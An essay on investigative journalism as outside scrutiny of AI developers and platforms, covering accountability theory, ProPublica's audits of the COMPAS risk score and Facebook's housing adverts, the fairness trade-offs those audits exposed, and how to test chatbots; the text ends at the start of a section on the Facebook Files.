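# Investigative journalism as adversarial scrutiny of AI developers and platforms

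## What it means to call journalism adversarial scrutiny

Investigative journalism is original reporting that establishes facts someone with power would prefer to keep from the public. Its usual subjects have been governments, police forces and large companies. Since the early 2010s, reporters have used the same methods to investigate platforms, the online services such as Facebook or X that host and rank what people post. They later began investigating AI developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that train and release advanced AI models. Reporters have tested these companies' software from outside, published their internal documents and interviewed their employees, often against the companies' wishes.

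Investigative journalism is a form of adversarial scrutiny, meaning that an outsider examines a subject without needing its consent or taking its account on trust. The most ambitious version of the idea is that reporters do this continuously, and that public oversight of technology companies depends on them.

### The argument in steps

The argument starts from the fact that a company's staff see its test results, complaints and internal disagreements, while outsiders see the product and the press release. Even an outsider who obtains some of the internal documents may struggle to work out who decided what. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), calls this the problem of many hands, because so many people handle a policy before it takes effect that no single person is clearly responsible for it.

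The organisation largely chooses what to disclose. In the Tow Center's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2014), Nicholas Diakopoulos, a scholar of computational journalism, set out the usual reasons for withholding information. Disclosure may reveal a trade secret to competitors, damage the company's reputation, or help people game the system, as spammers would if a search engine published its ranking formula. Some of these reasons are respectable, but a company that acted on them in good faith would still withhold things the public has an interest in knowing.

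Laws that compel disclosure narrow the gap but do not close it. Diakopoulos gives the example of a 2007 American statute that requires federal agencies to report on their data mining. In its 2012 report, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence stated that it had done none during the period. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the National Security Agency gave a very different picture of data mining in American intelligence. The office and the agency are separate bodies, so the statement may have been literally true, but readers could not have learned from it what the agency was doing.

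So someone has to investigate without permission. This last step is the weakest in the argument, because the need for an investigator doesn't mean the investigator must be a reporter. A court, a regulator, an academic or a business rival might do the job. Reporters' advantage is mostly practical, since they need no statute, licence or contract before they start. The further claim that oversight *depends* on them is harder to defend. It requires evidence that those other bodies would have acted later, or not at all, without the reporting, and that evidence can only come from particular cases.

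### Method and tone

"Adversarial" describes how a reporter gathers and checks evidence. The reporter looks for material the subject has not screened, such as documents, test results and testimony from people with relevant knowledge. She treats the official account as a claim to check. Before publication, she puts her findings to the subject and prints the answer, a practice known as the right of reply.

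The right of reply is a test of the story as well as a courtesy, because the subject often holds the facts that would disprove it. During the 2012 American presidential campaign, ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, collected thousands of emails from the Obama campaign and surveyed the people who had received them to infer how the campaign tailored its messages. In one instance the reporters concluded that the campaign was selecting recipients by age. After the election, an editor told Diakopoulos, they learned that it had selected by donation history, which correlated with age. The reporters had independent evidence and a healthy distrust of the campaign, but they still got this wrong, in part because nobody inside the campaign would talk to them.

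Journalists also have to distrust sources whose account suits the story. In *Public Opinion* (1922), Walter Lippmann complained of newspapers that had announced Lenin's death six times on the word of a source with a record of false reports. He wrote that the real news was "Helsingfors Says Lenin is Dead". An allegation from a disgruntled employee needs as much care as a denial from the company's press office.

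Adversarial scrutiny does not require a hostile tone, and a hostile tone can hide a lack of scrutiny. People who follow AI closely complain that many articles either rewrite company publicity or express distaste for Silicon Valley, and neither kind involves much checking. An essay on the press and universities from the Knight First Amendment Institute treats biased precommitments as incompatible with good reporting. It describes editors as an internal check because they discuss with reporters which stories to pursue and when the facts are strong enough to publish. The essay also considers whether journalists hold to stricter norms of impartiality within a story than in their choice of topic. Investigative journalists probably do. A reporter picks a target because she suspects something, and newsrooms seldom publish investigations that found nothing. A long run of exposés is therefore poor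 evidence of how often companies misbehave, even if every one of them is accurate.

### Accountability and the limits of the press

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the body to which the actor answers, such as a court, a regulator, a parliament or sometimes a single person. The relationship has three stages. First, the actor must inform the forum about its conduct and justify it. The forum can then question the actor and dispute both the facts and the reasons. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For Bovens, the *possibility* of consequences, even if nobody imposes them, distinguishes accountability from merely providing information. On this definition, a company that publishes a candid report on itself is transparent but has not yet been held to account.

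Bovens was writing about public authorities, chiefly those of the European Union, but the scheme fits companies well enough. Reporters supply the first stage, though the information often comes out over the company's objection. They supply part of the second, since they can ask questions but a company has no duty to answer them. At the third stage, they cannot impose formal penalties such as fining the company, ordering a product off the market or removing the chief executive.

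The word "formal" is needed because Bovens accepts that a journalist may act as a forum, and he counts bad publicity among the informal consequences. His example is Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner whose public image and career collapsed under coverage of allegations of nepotism and corruption. How much bad publicity hurts depends on what the subject stands to lose. A company whose customers have no alternative can withstand brief bad coverage more easily than a politician, who depends on reputation.

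Of the bodies Bovens discusses, ombudsmen and audit offices most resemble an investigative newsroom. They expose waste or mismanagement and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them, so parliament has to press the minister, who then presses the agency. Reporting on technology companies works through a similar chain. A reporter discovers something hidden, an outlet publishes it, a body with the power to act takes it up, and either that body forces a change or the company concedes one.

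Any link can fail, and the third is the most vulnerable. *What is Algorithmic Accountability?*, a chapter in an open textbook from ROTEL, describes journalists who began auditing algorithms, but says consumers still lacked adequate protection because there was no enforceable regulation. When regulators lack the power to act, others may have it. Diakopoulos describes websites that posted police mug shots of people who might never have been convicted and charged them for removal. Several American states passed laws against the practice, some credit card companies stopped processing payments for the worst sites, and Google lowered the sites in its rankings. Google and the payment companies had power over these sites that no newspaper had. More recently, the technology news site 404 Media reported that an AI image platform was producing pictures that might count as child pornography, and a cloud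 computing provider cut ties with the platform.

The last link is also hard to establish, because a change that follows a newspaper story may have had another cause. Lippmann observed that infant mortality often fell after officials published comparative statistics on it. The figures may have shamed city governments into action, but governments that had begun to count infant deaths may already have begun to prevent them. Similarly, a regulator may have had a file open before a story appeared, or the company may have planned the change anyway. Researchers have tried to measure the effect of reporting across many companies, but judging the effect of a single story requires looking at dates, documents and the reasons given by the people involved.

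### From governments to companies

American constitutional lawyers call this function of journalism the "checking value." Vincent Blasi's *The Checking Value in First Amendment Theory* (1977) examined the idea that free expression is valuable partly because it checks the abuse of official power. Blasi distinguished this value from those that had dominated interpretation of the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech and a free press, since 1919. He was concerned with government power, and later writing has mostly kept that focus. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Reinvigorating the Press Clause Through Negative Theory*, for example, describes the checking function as reporting on the government's performance and misconduct.

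Part of the reasoning also applies to companies. People with a great deal of power are poor reporters of their own abuses, and they can often weaken the other controls on them. *The Challenge of Holding Big Business Accountable*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, argues that very large firms influence the rules so that their conduct stays legal, and that when they do break the law, they can weaken both private lawsuits and public enforcement. If so, exposure matters more when the firm is large. But the article also argues that size weakens the control that concern for reputation provides, so exposure alone may achieve less.

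Other parts apply poorly to companies. A government can imprison people and take their property by force, and one can reasonably argue that abuse of that power is different in kind. Governments also owe the public explanations that companies do not. Voters can remove a government, and freedom-of-information laws give reporters a legal claim to its files but not to a private company's. Diakopoulos notes that even when a US federal agency runs a company's software, a trade-secret exemption lets the agency refuse to release the code. Nieman Lab (2018) described trade-secret exemptions as a standing constraint on reporters who investigate algorithms.

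Another difference is that a newspaper investigating the government does not usually belong to it, but may well belong to a company, and newspapers have relied on other companies' advertising for much of their history. In *Private Power, the Press, and the Constitution*, C. Edwin Baker (1993) argued that owners and advertisers make the press too timid in exposing abuses of power, especially private power. He cited a survey in which 33 per cent of editors at American newspaper chains said they would not feel free to run a story that damaged their parent firm. Baker acknowledged that his thesis needed careful substantiation, and the survey measured how editors felt rather than how many stories they dropped. His concern is still relevant, however, because some news organisations now take money from the AI companies they cover. Such an outlet risks capture, which is the loss of independence that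 occurs when a watchdog comes to rely on those it watches.

### Investigating software from outside

Companies are easier to investigate than governments in one respect, because anyone can use their products. Diakopoulos built a method on this and called it algorithmic accountability reporting. His journal article *Algorithmic Accountability* presents it as a way to reveal the power structures, biases and influences of computational systems in society. The Tow Center report introduces it as a "more adversarial approach" for cases where neither law nor self-interest leads a company to disclose information.

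The method centres on reverse engineering, which means working out how a system behaves by studying it in operation. Diakopoulos points out that an algorithmic black box has two openings, an input and an output. A reporter who varies the inputs and records the outputs can form a theory of what happens between them without reading the code. This is easiest when she can observe both, as in *The Wall Street Journal*'s study of online pricing. The newspaper simulated visits to online shops from different places, with different browsers and user profiles, and compared the prices. At Staples, an office supplier, the distance to a rival's store explained about 90 per cent of the pricing pattern.

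In the harder case, a journalist can see only the outputs. New York City's education department scored teachers with a statistical model, and news organisations obtained the scores through a freedom-of-information request, but not the data used to produce them. The correlation between the scores of the same teacher with different classes or pupils was only 24 per cent, so they could show that the scores were mostly noise, but not explain why.

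Results of this kind require caution. Companies constantly change their systems and run experiments on their own users, which may look like noise or discrimination to an outsider. The programming interface a reporter queries may also behave differently from the product customers use. Michael Keller of The Daily Beast encountered this problem when he investigated which sensitive words the iPhone did not correct, and he had to script simulated phones to type like people. The method also shows what a system does, but not whether its makers intended that or knew about it. Diakopoulos therefore urged reporters to combine it with interviews and documents.

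### The searchlight

Nearly a century before most of this reporting, Lippmann raised an objection that applies to the word "continuous". He wrote that the press is "like the beam of a searchlight that moves restlessly about", lighting up one episode and then another. He thought that people could not govern a society by seeing such episodes alone.

He gave two reasons, and neither blamed journalists for being lazy or corrupt. The first was that investigation is expensive. Establishing the truth about steelworkers in the Pittsburgh district had taken a staff of investigators, a great deal of time and several thick volumes, and no daily paper could do that routinely. The second was that a problem generally becomes news only when there is an overt event. Bad conditions in a factory become news when the workers strike, or when a health board reports an unusual number of deaths. He illustrated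 this with the baseball player Babe Ruth, who was once timed by a reporter while speeding to a game. Newspapers cannot time every motorist, so they depend on police records to report on speeding in general.

If the objection holds for AI developers, the failings that come to light will be those that produce a lawsuit, a resignation, a leak or a visible accident. A safety test that a company quietly skipped, with no ill effect so far, would stay hidden because it produces none of these.

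Lippmann's own remedy was to build the record-keeping that journalism lacks. He proposed a permanent intelligence bureau for each department of the US government, with protected funds, life tenure for its staff and the right to examine all papers and question any official. He called the bureaus' work "continuous investigation", in contrast to the sensational and spasmodic inquiries of Congress. He expected that record-keeping in industry would one day have to be independent of directors and shareholders. He also saw a danger that the experts would enjoy their power and start to pass on only the facts they thought appropriate. The Bulwark's *Public Opinion at 100* finds his diagnosis clear-eyed but his solutions unworkable.

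Defenders of the press have two replies. One is that reporters can cover a subject as a beat, a standing assignment, instead of arriving after each disaster. Diakopoulos, in *The Algorithms Beat*, wrote that such a beat was beginning to form around algorithms. The other is that the prospect of press scrutiny can affect conduct that reporters have not yet examined. Bovens notes that actors anticipate the negative judgements of a forum and adjust their policies beforehand. An executive who thinks a memo may leak might write a different memo, stop writing memos, or make a different decision. This second reply seems to me to rest too often on assertion, but the effect can be measured. Neither reply shows that reporters watch everything all the time, and their scrutiny remains intermittent even though the possibility of exposure may be continuous.

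### Red teams, auditors and inspectors

Red-teamers, auditors and regulators also examine AI systems. In red-teaming, staff or invited outsiders attack a company's system to find its weaknesses, often before release. In a commissioned audit, a company pays an outside firm to assess its system. In an inspection, a regulator uses legal powers to examine the system directly. Arrangements vary, but these methods and journalism typically differ as follows.

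| | Who grants access | Who sets the question | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigative reporting | Nobody; reporters rely on public products, records and sources | The newsroom | The newsroom, subject to laws such as libel |
| Company red-teaming | The company | The company, sometimes with the testers | Usually the company |
| Commissioned audit | The company, by contract | The company and the auditor | Whoever the contract names |
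| Regulator's inspection | A statute | The regulator, within its powers | The regulator, subject to confidentiality rules |

In the first three rows, greater access comes with less independence. A red team can examine a model months before its release, which a reporter can almost never do. But the company chooses what the team may test and may keep the results private, and an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. A reporter sees far less but answers to nobody at the company. She is also well placed to learn whether managers acted on the red team's findings, which most red teams are not asked to check. Inspection combines access with independence and comes closest to Lippmann's bureaus, but only where a legislature has passed the statute and funded the inspectors.

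### The call for more reporters, and for staff who talk to them

Since early 2025, several people in the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, funders and campaigners who worry that advanced AI could do grave harm, have argued that journalism on AI is badly neglected. Around that time, Shakeel Hashim of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which trains and places reporters, estimated that only some 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time and roughly 100 part-time. The figure is rough and now dated, but if it was even nearly right, the press could scrutinise only a small part of the field. The usual explanations are that revenue from clicks does not pay for long investigations and that the subject is technically hard. Diakopoulos's 2014 Tow Center report had already noted the same shortage, finding few journalists with the skills to investigate an algorithm in depth.

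Advocates say AI coverage has already influenced policy. They credit Euractiv's reporting on the EU AI Act negotiations with helping to keep general-purpose models covered by the law, and an essay by Ian Hogarth in the *Financial Times* with building the political will for the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce. They hedge these claims with a "may" and a "reportedly", and they have a stake in the field's growth. Hogarth's essay was also an argument, and Euractiv was following a legislative process, so the two cases are evidence that writing about AI can influence governments but much weaker evidence that adversarial scrutiny of the companies is effective.

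Reporters need sources inside AI labs because outside tests cannot establish what a company knew. Some lab employees justify their jobs to themselves by thinking they would become whistleblowers if things went badly enough. Advocates of talking to reporters say that whistleblowing is very hard, and even harder for someone who has never spoken to a journalist, so these employees should start with low-stakes conversations. They add that if safety-minded staff keep silent, reporters will hear mainly from company publicists and lobbyists.

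The common objection is that journalists misquote people. Advocates answer that this happens less often than people think, and that errors tend to occur in the background passages that matter least to the source. Critics respond that a reporter can mislead by choosing what to include, without misquoting anyone, and that even if only one statement in ten is wrong, it may be the most important one.

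A less discussed problem is that sources can easily steer the coverage. Talking to reporters appeals to employees partly because a single quotation can connect a story about one product to the wider dangers of AI. Reporters should be wary of this, because an employee who fears catastrophe has an interest in how the story comes out, just as the company's spokesperson does. A reporter who lets him frame the story has replaced one interested party's account with another's. She has to ask him for the document behind his claim, look for a second person who saw it, and ask the company to respond to what she has found.

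## Testing algorithms from outside: ProPublica on COMPAS and on Facebook's housing adverts

The outside tests that Diakopoulos described are a form of algorithm audit, which systematically checks an automated system's outputs to find out how it treats different people or inputs. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, add that an audit measures a particular system against stated expectations for the sake of accountability.

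In 2016 ProPublica published audits of COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending, and of Facebook's housing adverts. It judged the adverts against federal law but had to choose its own standard for COMPAS, and researchers soon began to argue about that choice.

### A secret score in the courts

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is software from the American company Northpointe that turns the answers to 137 questions into risk scores from 1 to 10. Some answers come from the defendant and others from criminal records. The questions include whether a parent ever went to prison and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, but none is about race. Northpointe treated the calculation as proprietary, so defendants could learn their scores but not how the company arrived at them.

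ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the May 2016 story that made COMPAS famous, describes how a risk score affected the sentence of Paul Zilly, a Wisconsin man who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in the county jail. The judge saw that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violence, rejected the deal and gave him two years in state prison. On appeal, Tim Brennan, one of Northpointe's founders, testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing. The judge cut the sentence by six months, to 18 months, and said he would probably have given that in the first place without COMPAS.

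Other bodies could have checked such scores for racial bias before ProPublica did. Eric Holder, then the US attorney general, asked the federal Sentencing Commission to study the question in 2014, but it launched no study. New York State began piloting COMPAS in 2001 and published its first comprehensive evaluation in 2012, but the evaluation did not cover race. Northpointe's own validation study compared overall accuracy for Black and white men but did not examine the types of error each group faced. This record supports the claim that oversight sometimes depends on reporters, at least in the sense that several better-placed institutions had not done the work. But ProPublica followed the approach of a Salvation Army researcher who had compared errors by race for a rival score in 2006.

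### From public records to error rates

The reporters chose Broward County, Florida, because it was a large jurisdiction that used COMPAS before trial and because Florida has strong open-records laws. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, they filed a public records request with the sheriff's office and received the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to hold before trial, so the reporters discarded scores from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people.

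To find out who had reoffended, the reporters then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. Clerical mistakes in names and dates caused some false matches. The reporters checked a random sample of 400 cases and found an error rate of 3.75 per cent, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points.

For most of the analysis, "reoffending" meant a new arrest within two years, a period taken from Northpointe's guide for practitioners. The reporters left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The reporters grouped medium and high scores together as higher risk because, according to the guide, supervision agencies take more interest in them. Using the developer's own definitions was shrewd because it left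 Northpointe less room to complain about them.

The comparison of errors covered 7,214 people, of whom 6,150 were Black or white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Share of those *without* a new arrest who had a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
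| Share of those *with* a new arrest who had a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those with a medium or high score who had a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS gave a medium or high score to Black defendants almost twice as often as to white ones. Among those who were, it gave a low score to white defendants far more often than to Black ones. The reporters also ran a regression that adjusted for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending, and found that Black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score. When they counted only scores of 8 and above as high risk, the false alarm rate for Black defendants was three times the rate for white defendants, a wider gap than before.

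The dataset has a flaw that ProPublica missed. Its criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so ProPublica could not follow anyone assessed after April 2014 for a full two years. It dropped these people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) estimates that the dataset therefore held over 40 per cent too many reoffenders, which raised the apparent reoffending rate from about 36 to 45 per cent. The mistake inflates the last row of the table but barely affects ProPublica's main finding, because the share of false alarms among people who did *not* reoffend does not depend on how many reoffenders the dataset contains. Newspapers seldom publish their notes, but ProPublica had published its data and calculations, so anyone could find the flaw.

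### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe disputed the analysis before publication and later issued a rebuttal. It argued that COMPAS was racially neutral because its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. The last row of the table shows the kind of accuracy it meant: roughly six in ten defendants with a medium or high score were arrested again, whether they were Black or white. Statisticians call this predictive parity. Other critics of ProPublica pointed out that COMPAS was also roughly calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their group.

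These are sensible properties to want in a score. If a 7 meant a 60 per cent risk for one racial group and a 40 per cent risk for another, a judge would have a reason to interpret the same score differently depending on the defendant's race.

Northpointe and ProPublica were describing the same table of scores and outcomes. Northpointe started with the people who had a high score and counted how many reoffended, while ProPublica started with the people who did not reoffend and counted how many had a high score. In Broward County, no score could have satisfied both tests without predicting reoffending almost perfectly.

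### Why both could be right

The proof is short. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that four quantities are tied together in any group of defendants:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

The terms have these meanings:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend. Predictive parity means that both groups have the same PPV.
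- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score labels low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score labels high risk.

The equation follows from counting, so it requires no assumption about how the software works. In a hypothetical example, a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. The score is fair by Northpointe's test, and it misses the same share of reoffenders in each group. The base rate is 0.5 in one group and 0.3 in the other.

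In the first group 500 people reoffend, and the score labels 65 per cent of them, or 325, as high-risk. A PPV of 0.6 means that six in ten high-risk labels are right, so the 325 correct labels come with about 217 wrong ones. The wrong labels fall on the 500 people who do not reoffend, which gives a false positive rate of about 43 per cent. In the second group 300 people reoffend, and the score labels 195 of them as high-risk. It also wrongly labels 130 of the 700 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 19 per cent. The rate is higher in the first group because its higher base rate leads to more wrong labels and leaves fewer people who do not reoffend.

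The same is true of ProPublica's data, where the base rate was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones. With base rates that far apart, any score that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates or both. Some critics had said ProPublica set its cut-off too low, but Chouldechova found that the imbalance persisted at a higher one.

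In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) reached a similar result for scores expressed as probabilities, without a cut-off. They required calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even nearly meeting the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies to risk estimates made by human judges as well as by software.

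### What the proof leaves open

One can read these results as clearing Northpointe. If every score with predictive parity produces the gap that ProPublica found, the gap alone is not evidence that COMPAS treats race improperly. That is a fair criticism of the story's subheading, which said flatly that the software was "biased against blacks". ProPublica's numbers supported a narrower claim, that wrong high-risk labels fell more heavily on Black defendants.

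The narrower claim still matters to defendants, because unequal false positive rates can lead to unequal penalties. Chouldechova considered a simple policy in which a high-risk label brings a fixed extra penalty. The average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants who would not reoffend is then the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's rates and an extra penalty of 12 months, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who would not reoffend, even if the score satisfied predictive parity.

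Chouldechova reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often about Black and white defendants. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, the predictions then remained 59 per cent correct for white defendants and rose from 63 to 69 per cent for Black defendants. A high-risk label would therefore indicate a greater risk of reoffending for a Black defendant than for a white one, and a judge who knew this might be tempted to treat Black defendants with that label more harshly. Whether that is worse than unequal false alarms is a moral question.

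The base rates are also disputable. The data record arrests, and police do not detect every crime or patrol every district equally. If officers arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference between 51 and 39 per cent reflects policing. Northpointe relied on the scores meaning the same thing for both groups, but in that case equal scores mean an equal chance of arrest, not necessarily of reoffending. The Broward records cannot show how large this effect is, because they contain only the offences that came to official attention.

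### What happened to COMPAS

Very little changed in the courts. Broward County officials told ProPublica that they had made no changes in response to the story or the research that followed it. Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant whose judge had cited his COMPAS score, was already challenging the use of such scores when the story appeared. The state's Supreme Court ruled against him in July 2016. The court mentioned the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe, as Stanford researchers noted in The Washington Post (2016), but allowed judges to keep using COMPAS in sentencing. In June 2017, the US Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

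Researchers responded far more energetically. By the end of 2016 four groups had independently concluded that no score could be fair in both senses. Kleinberg told ProPublica that he had hoped to fix the problem when he first heard of the dispute, but that after downloading ProPublica's data he and his co-authors saw that they couldn't. His account is unusually direct evidence that a news story led to a piece of research. Scholars were already studying discrimination by algorithms, but ProPublica gave them a concrete dispute and a free dataset, and many built on both.

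### Buying adverts on Facebook

ProPublica audited Facebook by buying an advert, which required no statistics. In October 2016 it used Facebook's ordinary advertising page to target people who were looking for a house and exclude anyone with an "affinity" for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people. ProPublica's *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race* reports that Facebook approved the advert 15 minutes later.

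Every advertiser could see Facebook's menu of exclusions, but the people they excluded could not. A Black family reading a newspaper in the 1960s could notice a "whites only" advert, but a Facebook user cannot notice an advert that never appears.

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids publishing a housing advert that indicates a preference based on race, religion, sex and several other characteristics. *The New York Times* lost a lawsuit under the act after proceedings in 1989 and agreed to screen its adverts. Facebook answered that its rules prohibited discrimination, and that "ethnic affinity" was not race because Facebook inferred it from the pages a person liked. It also said advertisers had legitimate reasons to exclude groups, such as comparing an English campaign with a Spanish one. It declined to explain why it had approved ProPublica's advert.

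ProPublica acknowledged in a clarification that its advert was in Facebook's housing categories but did not offer a home. So the reporters had shown that the tool allowed the exclusion and that Facebook's review let it through, but not yet that Facebook would accept an illegal advert for an actual flat.

In November 2016, *Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016) reported that Facebook would stop advertisers using ethnicity to target or exclude people in adverts for housing, jobs or credit. The following February, the company promised stronger enforcement.

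A year after the first story, ProPublica tested Facebook again. This time the reporters bought dozens of adverts for rental housing, which corrected the weakness of the original test. They asked Facebook to exclude groups including African Americans, Jews, Spanish speakers and people interested in wheelchair ramps, according to the Benton Institute's *Facebook (Still) Letting Housing Advertisers Exclude Users by Race*. FlowingData's *Facebook still allowed race exclusion for housing advertisers* (2017) noted that Facebook approved every advert within minutes.

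The second test damaged Facebook more than the first because it checked whether the company had kept its promise. Within about a week, Facebook stopped all advertisers from excluding racial groups while it studied the problem. Sheryl Sandberg, its chief operating officer, announced this in a letter to African-American members of Congress. Reuters' *Facebook Suspends Ad Targeting That Allows for Discrimination* (2017) linked the letter to ProPublica's report. In this case, the timing and the company's conduct make it hard to doubt that the reporting caused the change.

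### The settlements of 2019 and 2022

Fair housing groups then ran their own tests and sued. By that point Facebook had blocked exclusion by race, but ProPublica and the groups found that they could still exclude people interested in Telemundo, a Spanish-language television network. An advertiser could use such an interest as a stand-in for ethnicity. Facebook approved many of the groups' adverts but rejected some of ProPublica's, which shows that two outsiders testing the same system may get different results.

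In March 2019 Facebook settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance, the American Civil Liberties Union and other plaintiffs. It agreed to move adverts for housing, jobs and credit into a separate system, where advertisers could no longer target people by age, sex or postcode. It also agreed to change "Lookalike Audience", a tool that finds users who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. The revised version, "Special Ad Audience", was a target of the next case.

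The Department of Housing and Urban Development, the federal regulator, had meanwhile opened a complaint on its own initiative and charged Facebook with discrimination. Facebook chose to have a federal court hear the charge, and the case passed to the Department of Justice. In June 2022 the department sued Meta, as the company was by then called, and settled with it on the same day. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, Meta had to:

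- stop using Special Ad Audience for housing adverts by the end of 2022;
- offer housing advertisers no targeting options that directly describe or relate to characteristics protected by the act;
- build a system to reduce differences in race, ethnicity and sex between the audience an advertiser selects and the users to whom Meta's software actually delivers the advert;
- give an independent reviewer the information needed to verify that system;
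- pay a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the act.

Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing. The penalty was trivial for a company of its size, so the review was the more serious part of the settlement. The consultancy Guidehouse became the reviewer and issued five compliance reports between June 2023 and October 2024, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* page. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists the order as running from 2022 to 2026.

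ProPublica deserves less credit for the 2022 settlement than for Facebook's concessions in 2016 and 2017. Its reporters had tested what advertisers could select. The government also challenged how Meta's software chose recipients within the selected audience, which reporters could not test by buying an advert and seeing it approved. The department's announcement credits the housing regulator's investigation and does not mention ProPublica. Still, Reuters dates the complaints about discriminatory advertising on Facebook to 2016, the year of the first story. It is reasonable to think that the reporting brought the subject to the regulator's attention, and that the regulator then used its powers to take the case much further than reporters could.

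### Why the outcomes differed

A statute already prohibited the conduct ProPublica found at Facebook. A regulator could open a case on its own initiative, and private groups could sue. The remedy was easy to describe because Facebook could remove the option.

The COMPAS investigation had none of these advantages. ProPublica could cite no statute that set a permissible false positive rate, and the proofs showed that reducing one kind of unfairness would increase another. The bodies with the power to act were also the software's customers, so a sheriff or state court that criticised COMPAS would have been criticising its own practice. Reputation may also have played a part, because Facebook depended on the goodwill of the public and of large advertisers, while Northpointe sold to government agencies. Two cases are too few to establish how much each difference contributed.

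Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic studies, along with examples from journalism, law firms, government and elsewhere, and found that only some audits lead to any form of accountability. The effects they list for journalism are regulatory action, lawsuits, reforms to the system and inspiration for research, which cover the results of both ProPublica investigations. The effects of academic audits were often unclear. The survey can't establish that a typical newspaper audit achieves more than a typical academic one, because Birhane and colleagues chose notable examples of journalism but collected academic papers in bulk. Within academia, they found that audits which named their targets publicly and involved journalists, activists and regulators tended to produce the most visible changes.

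### Applying the method to chatbots

Both of ProPublica's audits relied on fixed outputs. Each Broward defendant had a score on file that later updates to COMPAS could not alter, and Facebook either approved an advert or rejected it. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, because it usually selects its words partly at random and because the company may replace the underlying model without telling users.

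The number of runs a reporter needs depends on the claim. A single saved conversation can prove that a chatbot is capable of a harmful answer, as reporters have shown with test accounts on Meta's chatbots, but not that such answers are common. A few good answers don't prove that a chatbot is safe, either. If it gives dangerous advice in 2 per cent of runs, a reporter who asks the question 50 times has a 36 per cent chance of never seeing the problem. If she sees no failures in 50 runs, she can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is below about 6 per cent. A claim about discrimination needs even more runs because she has to compare two rates, for example by changing only the name in a request and repeating each version many times.

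Journalists have begun to work at this scale. In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center gave eight chatbots extracts from 200 news articles and asked them to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The chatbots answered more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. The design has the same strength as the COMPAS study, because the researchers could check every reply against a known answer instead of relying on their own opinion.

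In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested how well chatbots answer questions about the news. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries questioned ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and judged about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing and similar qualities. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. The large sample reduces the influence of any single odd reply, and using many newsrooms makes it less likely that the result reflects one country or language. But the grades rest on judgement, and broadcasters have a commercial interest in showing that chatbots are a poor substitute for their own services. The companies have also released newer models since then, so the figure applies only to the products of mid-2025.

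Reporters can account for changing versions by repeating their tests, and ProPublica's return to Facebook shows how effective this can be. Repeat tests of a chatbot are harder to interpret, because if the answers improve, the company may have fixed the general fault or patched only the published questions. A careful reporter would therefore keep some questions unpublished for the next round, save every answer with its date and settings, and test the product that the public uses. She may have to break the platform's rules to do this, since many platforms restrict automated tests and false accounts.

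Even with a well-designed test, a reporter learns only how the system answers the questions she thought to ask. The company has logs of what millions of people asked and how its system replied, and it may have studied them.

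## Leaked internal research: the Facebook Files

In September 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* began to publish some of what Facebook had learned from studying its users. The series, called the Facebook Files, drew on research reports, staff discussions and presentations that an employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. ProPublica's adverts had shown what Facebook's system would accept, while the leaked files showed what people inside the company knew about its products and, in some cases, when they knew it.

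### What internal documents can prove

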